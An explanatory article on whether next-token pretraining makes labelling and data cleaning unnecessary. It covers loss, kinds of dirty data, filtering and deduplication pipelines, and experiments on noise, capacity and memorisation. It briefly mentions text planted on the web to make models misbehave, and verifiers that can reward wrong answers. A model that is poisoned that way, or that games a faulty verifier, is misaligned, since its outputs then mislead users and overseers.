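# Does next-token pretraining make labelling and data cleaning unnecessary?

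## How next-token training works, and what counts as a label or as dirty data

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Developers train them in two phases. Pretraining comes first and takes longest: the network does next-token prediction on trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. Post-training covers everything after that, and turns the predictor into an assistant or into an agent that carries out tasks. From outside, modern AI can look like a large collection of separate techniques, but Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most of them as ways of harnessing one predictor. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

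Pretraining needs no annotators because the correct answer to each prediction is the next token in the text. Some people argue that the text needs no cleaning either, because an error is still a fact about what people write, and a model can learn it as one. Whether that follows depends on how the model is trained and what is wrong with the text.

### One prediction, worked through

Suppose a page in the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The model receives the first five words and returns, with made-up numbers, a probability of 0.80 for "Paris", 0.05 for "Lyon" and 0.001 for "Copenhagen", with the remainder spread thinly over the rest of its vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability of the token that really came next and takes the negative logarithm: −ln 0.80 is about 0.22. If the page had read "The capital of France is Copenhagen", the same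 prediction would have cost −ln 0.001, about 6.9. The average of this cost over all positions in the text is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of predictions. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, so the network gives a little more probability to the tokens that did come next. Throughout training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it rather than from its own earlier guesses.

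A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. Developers often report perplexity, $e^L$, instead of loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The predictor with the lowest average loss reproduces the frequencies in the text. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the pages with this phrase continue with "Copenhagen" and the rest with "Paris", and nothing earlier on the page indicates which. A model that gives "Copenhagen" the probability $p$ has an average loss of $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. So if one page in a hundred is wrong, the best predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of 1%. If earlier words do indicate which pages are wrong (because they show that the page is from a joke site, say), the best predictor uses them, and gives "Copenhagen"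 a high probability on those pages and a low one on almost all others.

### A target is not quite a label

Supervised learning, the older way to train a classifier, uses examples paired with labels. An annotator reads the sentence "The movie wasn't that great" and labels it "negative", and the classifier learns to produce that label from the sentence. If the annotator mistakenly labels it "positive", training pushes the classifier towards that wrong answer.

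A label is a judgement, by a person or a program, of what the right output is or how good an output is. The target in next-token prediction involves no such judgement, because it is whatever token comes next in the text. If a page continues with "Copenhagen", the target is "Copenhagen", even if the page is factually wrong. As the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* puts it, "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision". Next-token training therefore seems to avoid both paying for trillions of annotations, which would be impossible to produce anyway, and the risk that the judgements behind them are wrong.

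Next-token training fully escapes bad labels only if the goal is to predict web pages. For someone who wants answers about France, the "Copenhagen" page acts as a bad label, and as the same chapter points out, nothing in the training algorithm enforces truth. The strongest defenders of unfiltered text accept this. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) call false statements in pretraining text "incorrectly labeled", and they expect a model that has seen the Copenhagen sentence often enough to learn the wrong capital. They dispute how much text of that sort there is. Both sides can therefore agree that targets may be false, but they disagree about how common false targets are, whether the surrounding text reveals them, and how much later training can repair.

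### Five kinds of dirty data

"Dirty" covers several different faults, and the case for cleaning may well come out differently for each.

*Random garbage* is text with no message in it, such as broken encodings, scraps of code or strings of letters. Mohri and colleagues made some for their experiments by inventing 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and stringing them together. They also shuffled the words within real web documents. The shuffled text still carries some information, because "France" and "Paris" appear in the same document and a model can learn that they are related.

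*Uninformative or repeated text*, such as cookie notices, navigation menus and the same press release on four hundred sites, is often perfectly accurate. But the model learns almost nothing from the four-hundredth copy of a press release, even though training on it takes as much compute as training on the first.

*Random factual errors* are mistakes with no pattern that a model could learn. For example, one page might date the fall of Constantinople to 1435, another to 1543, and a third to 1452. Because the wrong dates differ, the right one (1453) remains the most frequent continuation and therefore, by the argument about frequencies above, the most probable.

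*Systematic falsehoods*, such as conspiracy theories and popular myths, follow a consistent rule or story, and the pages that repeat them agree with one another. A model can learn such a story as easily as the truth, and on some topics the false version may be more common.

*Harmful or planted text* includes abuse, usable instructions for making weapons, and documents that somebody has put on the web to make models trained on them misbehave. Text can belong in this category whether or not it is true, and a correct recipe for a nerve agent is worse than an incorrect one.

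Mohri and colleagues suspect that training text does a language model little harm if it merely looks different from the text one cares about, but does more harm if it looks the same and continues differently. If that is right, random strings should be the least harmful of these kinds of dirty data, and a polished encyclopedia-style article full of false claims the most harmful. In any case, an experiment with random strings is weak evidence about propaganda.

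### Where people clean and where they label

Most companies keep their training recipes private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its own in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Pretraining takes up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The human work at this stage is filtering out documents, by rules or with a trained quality classifier, and deciding how much to draw from each source. A short "midtraining" stage follows, with 100 billion tokens. It still uses next-token prediction, but the developers choose the material far more carefully, and more than half of it is synthetic maths problems, question-and-answer pairs and written-out reasoning. Another short stage trains the model to handle long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47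 days on the institute's cluster of up to 1,024 chips, compared with about nine days for post-training.

Post-training starts with fine-tuning, in which the model sees instructions with good responses and learns to predict the responses. The loss is the same negative logarithm as before, but every target token is now also a label, because a person or program has picked each response as the right thing to produce. Many developers, including the Olmo team, then add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one marked, usually by a person.

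The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Instead of imitating text, the model writes its own answer to a maths problem or programming task. A verifier, such as a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, determines whether the answer earns a reward. Training makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward is also a label, though it costs little to produce, and a faulty verifier can reward wrong answers.

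Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. A very low pretraining loss therefore does not prove that a model will do what its users want.

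### From web crawl to training set

Most public datasets are built from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's series of snapshots of the web. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) turned all the snapshots from before 2023 into a pool, an unfiltered collection of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens from which they and others could draw filtered training sets. Their own filtered set, DCLM-Baseline, has become a standard point of comparison, and the steps used to build it are typical.

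The first step is text extraction. The crawl stores web pages as code, so a program has to separate the main text from the menus, footers and advertisements. Next, for language detection, a small classifier estimates what language each document is in. *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, keeps a document only if its classifier is more than 50% confident that the document is in English.

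Rules then remove pages from addresses on lists of spam and adult sites, along with documents that are very short, very long, repetitive, or full of symbols. One common rule requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight ("the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with"). This rule removes a page of product codes but keeps almost any English paragraph.

Deduplication removes copies, which are very common. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and had 38.8 billion left after applying the rules and the English filter. Two thirds of those were exact copies of others. Removing these and near-copies, such as articles that differ only in their headers, left 9.8 billion. Finally, the team cut long passages that recur across pages. The order of the steps varies a little between teams (Ettinger and colleagues detect the language only after applying most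 of their rules), though this makes little difference overall.

The rules cannot catch text that is well formed but has little content. *FLUX* (2026) explains that pipelines generally need a trained model for this, so a quality classifier comes last. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of web text that had already passed the rules. The good examples came from a collection of instructions with answers and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier scores every remaining document by its resemblance to the good examples, and Li and colleagues keep the top 10%. Ettinger and colleagues instead sort the web text into 24 topics and, using their quality scores, 20 grades. They drop the worst text and repeat the best up to seven times.

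This process therefore uses labels, even though nobody read and graded the 400,000 documents individually. Somebody decided which sources count as good, and each document took the label of its source. These labels reflect style and usefulness. No step in the pipeline checks statements against the facts, so it can keep a fluent article about a conspiracy and discard a clumsy but accurate forum post. Many developers also filter out toxic text. According to *Large Language Models*, such filters wrongly flag harmless writing in minority dialects, and models trained on the remaining text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity.

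After these steps, DCLM-Baseline holds 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. Not all of the removed text is dirty. When Mohri and colleagues applied the filters to a random sample of the same pool, the English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, and a well-written page in Portuguese isn't dirty in any of the five senses above. But the filters also remove a great deal of ordinary English text, which raises the question of what a model could have learned from it.

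There are four answers to whether a model that learns from the text's own next tokens still needs people to clean the text or label its outputs. The first is to keep all the text, because a large enough model can learn which people make which errors and still learn from the rest of the page. The second is to filter, because poor text uses up limited computing time and model capacity. The third is to have people label outputs, because even a perfect model of what people write still has to learn from somebody which kind of writing is wanted. The fourth is to keep the poor text but mark it, rewrite it or change its place in the training order, so that the model learns what is useful in it without treating it as good text.

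## The case for keeping everything: errors as information about the writer

*Text Is the Universal Interface*, an essay by the pseudonymous AI writer roon (2022), describes how researchers changed their habits. They had once tried to make every example in a dataset pristine. Then many of them noticed that the amount of data mattered more than almost anything else, and by 2022 they were feeding their models "barely filtered, mostly unedited scrapes of the internet". That description is now out of date, because pipelines like that of Li and colleagues discard most of the data they start with. But the essay records the observation behind the case for keeping everything, which is that models had become remarkably good by training on text that nobody had corrected.

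*The limit of language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the days of GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, argues that predicting text really well requires predicting whatever produced it. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a model that predicts the text well has to learn something about dogs. What produces a text is partly the writer, with all the writer's knowledge, opinions and bad habits, and partly the world, because a great deal of text (log files, research papers, industry reports) records what somebody observed or measured.

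A commenter on the post objected that "the input is a babel of unreliable and contradictory opinions". Many of these opinions are false, so a model that learns to imitate any of them might form a picture of the nonsense on the internet instead of the world. Another participant replied that predicting reports of reality rewards a model for learning how reality works, and that style and presentation often distinguish fact from fiction. This reply was based on personal experience with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which seemed to have a coherent picture of the world and not to confuse factual text with fiction.

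That is thin evidence, and the post itself concedes that people never write down much of what they know, and that the existing text may fit several possible worlds equally well. Another commenter called language models "a very good solution to the wrong problem", because their training rewards a good map of the text, which is not quite the same as a good map of the world.

Still, the two sides are less opposed than they look, because a model could learn from all of the text and also distinguish between the kinds of people who wrote it. It would learn to predict what conspiracy theorists write and what chemists write, and to infer which of them is probably writing a given page.

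### A mixture of writers

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write the prediction of such a model as a weighted sum. In slightly different notation, with $w$ for the next token, $c$ for the context (the text so far) and $s$ for a kind of source:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\,P(w \mid s, c)$$

The first factor is the probability that this kind of source wrote the context. The second is the probability that such a source would continue with this token. As the previous section showed, the best predictor reproduces the frequencies in the text, and this sum gives those frequencies when several kinds of writer produced the text. The text doesn't need source labels, and the network doesn't need to contain a list of sources, but it has to predict as if it had one.

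The weights come from Bayes' rule. $P(s \mid c)$ is proportional to $P(s)\,P(c \mid s)$, the source's frequency multiplied by its probability of writing this context.

Suppose, using the capital of France example again, that careful writers produce 80% of the text and write "Paris" 99% of the time, while careless writers produce the other 20% and write "Paris" only 40% of the time. If the context gives no clue about which kind of writer produced it, the best predicted probability of "Paris" is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.40, or about 0.87. Now suppose the page contains a cue, such as a string of misspellings, that is nine times likelier in careless text. The odds that the writer is careless rise from 0.2:0.8 to 1.8:0.8, a probability of about 0.69, and the predicted probability of "Paris" falls to about 0.58.

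| What the context shows | Probability that the writer is careless | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| A cue nine times likelier in careless text | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| A cue nine times likelier in careful text | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| One earlier mistake of the same sort | 0.94 | 0.44 |

In the last row, the page has already got a similar fact wrong, which careless writers do 60% of the time and careful writers 1%. A single mistake of this kind is better evidence of which kind of writer produced the page than the misspellings are. A model that had never seen careless pages could not use this information about the writer.

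By the same arithmetic, a page without cues that gives the wrong capital has a 94% chance of coming from a careless writer. Training a model built explicitly as a mixture would therefore put about 94% of the correction into its estimate of what careless writers say, and only 6% into its estimate of what careful writers say. A neural network might not divide the correction this way, and experiments are needed to show whether real models use such cues.

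If the model always outputs its single most probable token ("greedy" decoding), its answer follows the majority, and one wrong page in eight does no damage. "Paris" is the most probable answer in every row of the table as long as the careless writers' wrong answers are scattered over many cities. But if a purely pretrained model samples its answer from its own probabilities, the style of the prompt matters. A badly spelled question resembles careless text, so the model will answer it wrongly more often than a question written in the style of an encyclopedia, even though in both cases it is correctly predicting how such text tends to continue.

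### Why gibberish costs so little

Random garbage is the easiest case for this argument, because no careful writer produces it. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training tokens is uniform gibberish, in which each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary is equally likely at every position. After a few tokens of it, the source is obvious. The best possible prediction is then $1/V$ for every token, at a cost of $\ln V$ each. The lowest loss on the whole training set is very nearly

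$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \ln V$$

No model can lower the second term, so the best predictor is the one that minimises the first, which is the same predictor that would have been best without the gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a clean-text loss of 3.0 and 5% gibberish, the average loss over the training set rises to about 3.39, but the loss on clean text stays at 3.0.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this with real training runs in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They pretrained copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on 8 billion tokens of web text, adding random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training set. Real garbage on the web repeats some symbols more than others, so they made about a hundred of the random tokens more frequent than the rest. They then measured the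 models' loss on unseen clean text.

With 5% noise the loss rose by 0.2%, and with 20% noise by about 1%. Even these increases overstate the harm from the noise itself, because a model with noise in its training set sees less clean text in the same number of steps. When Ru and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of clean text, the gap shrank. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with random noise had a lower loss than the model trained on clean text. Ru and colleagues suspect that a little noise makes a model more robust, but leave the question open.

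The derivation above treats the model as free to make any prediction in any context. A real network has a limited number of parameters, so learning the noise might cost it something elsewhere. Ru and colleagues have a proof for this case too. Let $p_c$ be the typical probability that a model trained only on clean text gives to the true next token in clean text, and $p_n$ the same for noise (each is $e^{-L}$ for the corresponding loss). Suppose that fitting the noise lowers the first by $\epsilon$ and raises the second by only $\epsilon/k$. Then noise leaves the best model unchanged as long as

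$$\alpha \le \frac{k\,p_n}{p_c + k\,p_n}$$

With made-up values of 0.05 for $p_c$ and 0.00002 for $p_n$, 5% noise does no harm if $k$ is at least about 130. For gibberish, $k$ should be large, because even a big effort to fit random tokens hardly improves the predictions. The proof assumes that no stretch of text could appear in both the clean text and the noise. Ru and colleagues point out that the same reasoning covers multilingual models. French is in a sense noise to a model of English, but the words show which language is in use, and a model can learn both.

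Ru and colleagues also report that noise causes damage on later tasks, but their averages for the simplest (linear) classifier show none. They froze each pretrained model and trained a small classifier on its internal features, using four standard tests: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on customer reviews and one on the topics of newsgroup posts. With the linear classifier, the model trained on clean text averaged 71.2%, and the models with 1%, 5% and 20% random noise averaged 71.3%, 71.1% and 71.3%.

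The drop of roughly 1.5 points that Ru and colleagues warn about came from a different kind of noise, drawn from a bell curve around the middle of the vocabulary list, so that the same few thousand tokens kept coming back. This noise is easier to learn and, as their theory predicted, the model trained with 5% of it had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained with 5% uniform noise. Yet its average with the linear classifier was only 69.8%. The drop disappeared with a slightly more flexible classifier (71.1%, against 71.0% for the clean model), so the result is fragile. But it does suggest that patterned noise can be worse than uniform noise, and that a lower next-token loss does not guarantee more useful features.

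Their remedy, Local Gradient Matching, changes how the classifier on top of the pretrained model learns, but not the pretrained model itself. It adds small random disturbances to the features during training and penalises differences between how the original and disturbed features would change the classifier. This makes the classifier less sensitive to small errors in its input, including any left by noisy pretraining. The method raised the noisy model's score from 69.8% to 70.7%, but it also raised the clean model's from 71.2% to 71.9%, and that of a much larger model, Llama-3-8B, from 75.5% to 77.1% on another set of tests. It therefore looks more like a generally better way to train classifiers than a specific remedy for noise. It also needs labelled examples of the task, so it gives little support for doing without labels.

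Ru and colleagues pretrained no model larger than 774 million parameters, and the junk-injection experiments of Mohri and colleagues better show what happens as compute grows. But theory and experiment agree well on text that nobody could mistake for writing.

### Raw labels against cleaned ones

Errors by people who are trying to answer the same question are harder to deal with, because they look like right answers. Statisticians know a version of this problem from supervised learning, when several annotators label each example and sometimes disagree. Should the classifier learn from every individual label, or from labels cleaned by majority vote?

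*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out when it is better to keep every annotator's label and when it is better to combine them by majority vote. (John Duchi also co-wrote *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*.) Suppose sixteen annotators split nine to seven over one photograph and agree unanimously on another. A majority vote gives each photograph one clean label and discards the split. A model trained on all 32 labels can also learn that the first photograph was a borderline case.

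The size of the advantage depends on whether the model's assumptions about how annotators err are correct. If they are, the variance of the classifier trained on raw labels falls as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of annotators per example, whereas with majority votes it falls only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Sixteen annotators therefore cut the variance by a factor of about sixteen with raw labels and about four with majority votes. Training on raw labels also produces calibrated probabilities, while a classifier trained on majority votes becomes increasingly overconfident as $m$ grows.

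The result reverses if the assumptions are wrong, for instance if the model treats all annotators as equally reliable when they are not. Extra annotators then stop reducing the variance of the classifier trained on raw labels, while the one trained on majority votes keeps improving at its slower rate. Cheng and colleagues therefore see practical value in cleaning when nobody can model the errors correctly. In their own experiments, on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, training on raw labels gave better accuracy and calibration than training on majority votes.

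Next-token training resembles the raw-label method because it keeps every page's answer, including the minority ones, and leaves the model to learn how often each kind of page is wrong. A large language model can also represent far more ways of being wrong than the simple classifiers in these theorems, which puts it nearer to the favourable case. This is only an analogy, because the theorems cover yes-or-no labels and annotators who all follow the same underlying rule, each more likely to be right than wrong on any example. Annotators who shared a false belief would violate that last condition, and majority voting would not help either.

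### Better than the people who wrote the text

If a model only reproduces the frequencies in its training text, its answers are, in a sense, about as good as the average writer's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Transcendence* for a model that learns from several experts, each equally likely to answer any given question. The model's predictions are the average of the experts' predictions. If it samples its answers from that average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

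But a model does not have to sample this way. Most systems have a "temperature" setting, and lowering it sharpens the probabilities before the model picks a token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. If each expert is usually right but they make mistakes in different places, the vote can be more accurate than any of them.

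Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next symbol in written records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at around 1500, well above the rating of any player in their training data. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably those where weak players are liable to blunder, but in different ways.

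The third model did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves varied less from one player to the next, and they suspect that this is the reason. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player with random lapses, but a 1500 player lacks knowledge that a 2000 player has, and most other 1500 players lack it too.

Abreu and colleagues repeated the exercise with facts. They invented a large network of fictional people, places and relations, and simulated experts who each knew only a fraction of it and had a random false belief about every other fact. Then they trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always picked its most probable answer. This is possible because about twenty experts agree on the right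 answer to each question, while the other eighty are spread over many different wrong answers. When the model sampled at normal temperature instead, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may fail. They answer that people write more about what they know. A lawyer comments on law more often than a cryptographer does, so the lawyer gets more weight in the mixture on legal questions. They prove that, with only two writers, ordinary sampling can beat both only if the better writer on a subject also tends to write about it more. In a second simulation, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's answers were nearly perfect, and they improved as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. But by their description,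 this simulation still drew each expert's false beliefs separately, so it shows the value of writers who stick to what they know but is a weak test against a myth that everybody repeats.

### What the argument needs

Modelling a mixture of careful and careless writers takes more capacity than modelling careful writers alone, because the model has to learn both versions of every fact and the cues that separate them. Uniform gibberish adds very little to this load, since the model only has to learn that anything could come next, but plausible mistakes add more because each kind has its own content. The argument for keeping everything therefore assumes a model with spare capacity and enough training to use it.

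The cues also have to be present in the text. Misspellings and a history of mistakes can identify a careless page, but a carefully edited page with one wrong date has neither. That case belongs in the first row of the table, where every wrong page takes some probability away from the right answer. The LessWrong reply about fact and fiction has the same limit, because a novel is usually recognizable as fiction, but a fabricated news report is written to look like news.

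Finally, the errors must differ from one another. In the last row of the table, "Paris" has a probability of 0.44, which makes it the greedy answer if the remaining 0.56 is spread over twenty cities. If all the careless writers believe that the capital is Lyon, "Lyon" has the whole 0.56 and the greedy answer is wrong, even though careful writers produced four fifths of the training text.

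## The case for filtering: bad text uses up compute and capacity

Advocates of filtering start from the fact that compute is limited. Training a language model takes roughly $6ND$ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 6.9 billion parameters that reads 138 billion tokens therefore needs about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, whatever the tokens contain. If half of them are cookie notices and product codes, half the compute goes into learning to predict them, and anything the model retains of them takes up parameters that could have held something else. Gibberish may well leave the best possible predictor unchanged, as the previous section showed, but developers can only train the best predictor that their compute and parameter count allow.

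Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made this argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said a random document from a leading laboratory's pretraining set is "total garbage", full of stock tickers and symbols, rather than the newspaper articles people imagine when they think of the internet. As a result, he said, "we have to build really big models to compress all that", and most of the compression is memory work. Karpathy would like capable models to refine the pretraining text so that it mainly teaches reasoning. He guesses that a "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters could then think well and look up most facts as needed.

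Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepts that carrying extra information uses compute but doubts that knowledge interferes with thinking. He thinks a version of himself that was just as clever but knew far less would be "kind of dumb" in practice. He also isn't sure that the stock tickers are worthless. He reasons that laboratories could easily filter them out by now, so "they must be doing something useful", but adds that he doesn't know enough to say.

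The case for filtering doesn't depend on who is right about the cognitive core, because even if knowledge always helps, useful facts and stock tickers still compete for training steps. Mowshowitz's point about the tickers is weaker, since it relies on the assumption that laboratories have already removed everything that isn't worth keeping. Karpathy also concedes much to the other side when he says that at scale "the noise washes away", though this leaves open how much scale is needed.

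### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity directly by training small models from scratch on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so one person's details amount to 47.6 bits.

To find out how much a model had learned, they added up its loss on the tokens that state the details, and ignored filler such as "received mentorship and guidance from". If that sum averages $p$ per person, the model still lacks $p/\ln 2$ bits about each (the division converts natural logarithms to bits). For $n$ people and $N$ parameters, the stored knowledge per parameter is

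$$R = \frac{n\,(47.6 - p/\ln 2) + \text{bits for the names}}{N}$$

A model scores the full 47.6 bits if it gives every detail with certainty, and zero if it can only guess. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Patel mentions a larger model in the interview, a Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the same rate, it could store only about one bit for every hundred training tokens.

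Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk data, so that seven of every eight tokens were drawn from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people. The pool was so large that most of them never appeared in training. The table converts their results into approximate bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appears | Length of training | Useful bits per parameter |
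|---|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Useful biographies only | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 7/8 junk | 100 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | 24 | 0.3 |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 100 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 300 | 24 | 1 |
| 7/8 junk about the same 1,000 people | 100 | 8 | 1 |

When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, junk cut the useful knowledge the model learned by a factor of twenty, even though the model saw every useful biography as often as before. The junk took up little of the model's capacity, because the model learned almost nothing about people who appeared at most once. It mainly increased the compute needed in this experiment, since it slowed the learning of the useful biographies and much longer training made up most of the loss.

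This junk did much more harm than the random tokens used by Ru and colleagues, which raised the loss on clean text by only about 1%. This was partly because there was more of it (seven eighths of the text, compared with at most a fifth), but also because it looked exactly like the useful text. A model can recognise gibberish after a few tokens, but nothing in a biography shows whether its subject will come up again.

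The runs with marked text support this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token in front of every useful biography, and the loss shrank from a factor of twenty to a factor of two. They compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of each page, and expect a model to discover by itself which domains are worth learning from. But they tested only the special token, and real domains are less reliable guides. (Marking text by source is a method in its own right, and an alternative to deleting it.)

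### What copies do

Uninformative copies in training data are wasteful, and they also change what a model writes. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word passage about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a web dataset whose makers had already removed many duplicates. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeats of any 50-token string. Each model then wrote 100,000 passages without a prompt.

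After one epoch, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original data were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training text. The figures were 0.19% and 0.14% for the two models trained on deduplicated data. When Lee and colleagues prompted the first model with the opening of a training document that had duplicates, it reproduced the continuation almost exactly more than 40% of the time. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting other text, and sometimes improved their perplexity by up to 10%, although they trained on fewer tokens. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that deduplication reduces memorisation, but suggests that no practical method catches every copy.

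Memorization like this is a problem for the view that a model can safely learn everything as a fact about what people write. A model that recites the wedding passage has correctly learned that the web contains it tens of thousands of times. If the passage had been somebody's phone number, predicting it correctly would have exposed private information.

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting new text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them unique and 10% from a small sample repeated many times. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as a model half its size trained without the repetition.

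Repeating a larger sample a few times did little harm, and so did repeating a tiny sample thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that repetition does the most harm in between, when the sample is small enough for the model to memorise but large enough to use up much of its capacity. This would also explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's junk about the same 1,000 people did no damage, since a thousand biographies take up very little capacity.

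Repeated data also damaged models' ability to copy from their own context. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by giving their models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row. With only 3% repeated data, at the most damaging number of repeats, some models copied as badly as normal models a third of their size. Their general loss suffered less, and was no worse than that of models about 15% smaller. Memorising the repeated data seems to have displaced some of the machinery the models use to draw on text in their context.

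These results are also a problem for filtering, because a developer who keeps only the best text has to repeat it sooner. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that a model still learns something from repeated tokens, but that the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats. The harm is greater for larger models and smaller collections of unique text.

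Duplicated text isn't always bad text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, removed duplicates across 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, working from the newest to the oldest. This left only 10% of one snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, after removing duplicates within it, and the removed text produced the better model. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Presumably the pages worth reading were still online years later, so newer snapshots contained them too and the 2013 copies were removed. Penedo and colleagues therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot.

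### What filters gained at equal compute

Li and colleagues built DataComp-LM to compare training sets fairly by changing only the text and keeping the network, the training program and the number of tokens the same. Their main score averages 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100. The results date from 2024 and the models are small by present standards, but they are still some of the best controlled comparisons.

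A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 28.8 billion tokens of web text cleaned only by rules, scored 27.5. Adding the best classifier of text quality raised the score to 30.2. Three of the seven methods tested on top of the rules lowered the score. The worst, which kept the pages that other pages were most likely to link to, scored 26.1.

The choice of good examples mattered even more, and a sensible-looking choice could do worse than using no quality classifier. A larger model (6.9 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens) scored 41.0 when trained on text picked by the DCLM-Baseline classifier, which used instructions and Reddit explanations as its good examples. With Wikipedia as the good examples, the score was 35.7, below the 36.9 for RefinedWeb, a dataset cleaned without a quality classifier. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for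 picking good training text.

When the filter works, though, it saves a lot of compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 51%. Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size scored 46% with about seven times as much training compute. To check whether leaked exam questions had raised their model's score, Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they could find from the training text and trained again, and the score did not fall.

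Penedo and colleagues used a classifier to select 1.3 trillion tokens that it rated as highly educational from their 15-trillion-token FineWeb dataset. They report that models trained on this subset, FineWeb-Edu, did far better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In Li and colleagues' comparison, with the same model size and 280 billion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU. So two filters that both aimed at helpful, explanatory text led to scores more than 13 points apart.

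These gains are evidence against Mowshowitz's suggestion that the junk must be useful, at least for models of this size. The suggestion could still be right for much larger compute budgets, and Mohri and colleagues find that using no filter works best once compute is high enough.

### What developers do now

Developers who publish their recipes still filter heavily. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best web text seven times in training Olmo 3 (2025) because they judged a seventh reading of an excellent page to be worth more than a first reading of a poor one. According to Li and colleagues, Nemotron-CC, another large open dataset, also builds on the DataComp-LM benchmark or its methods.

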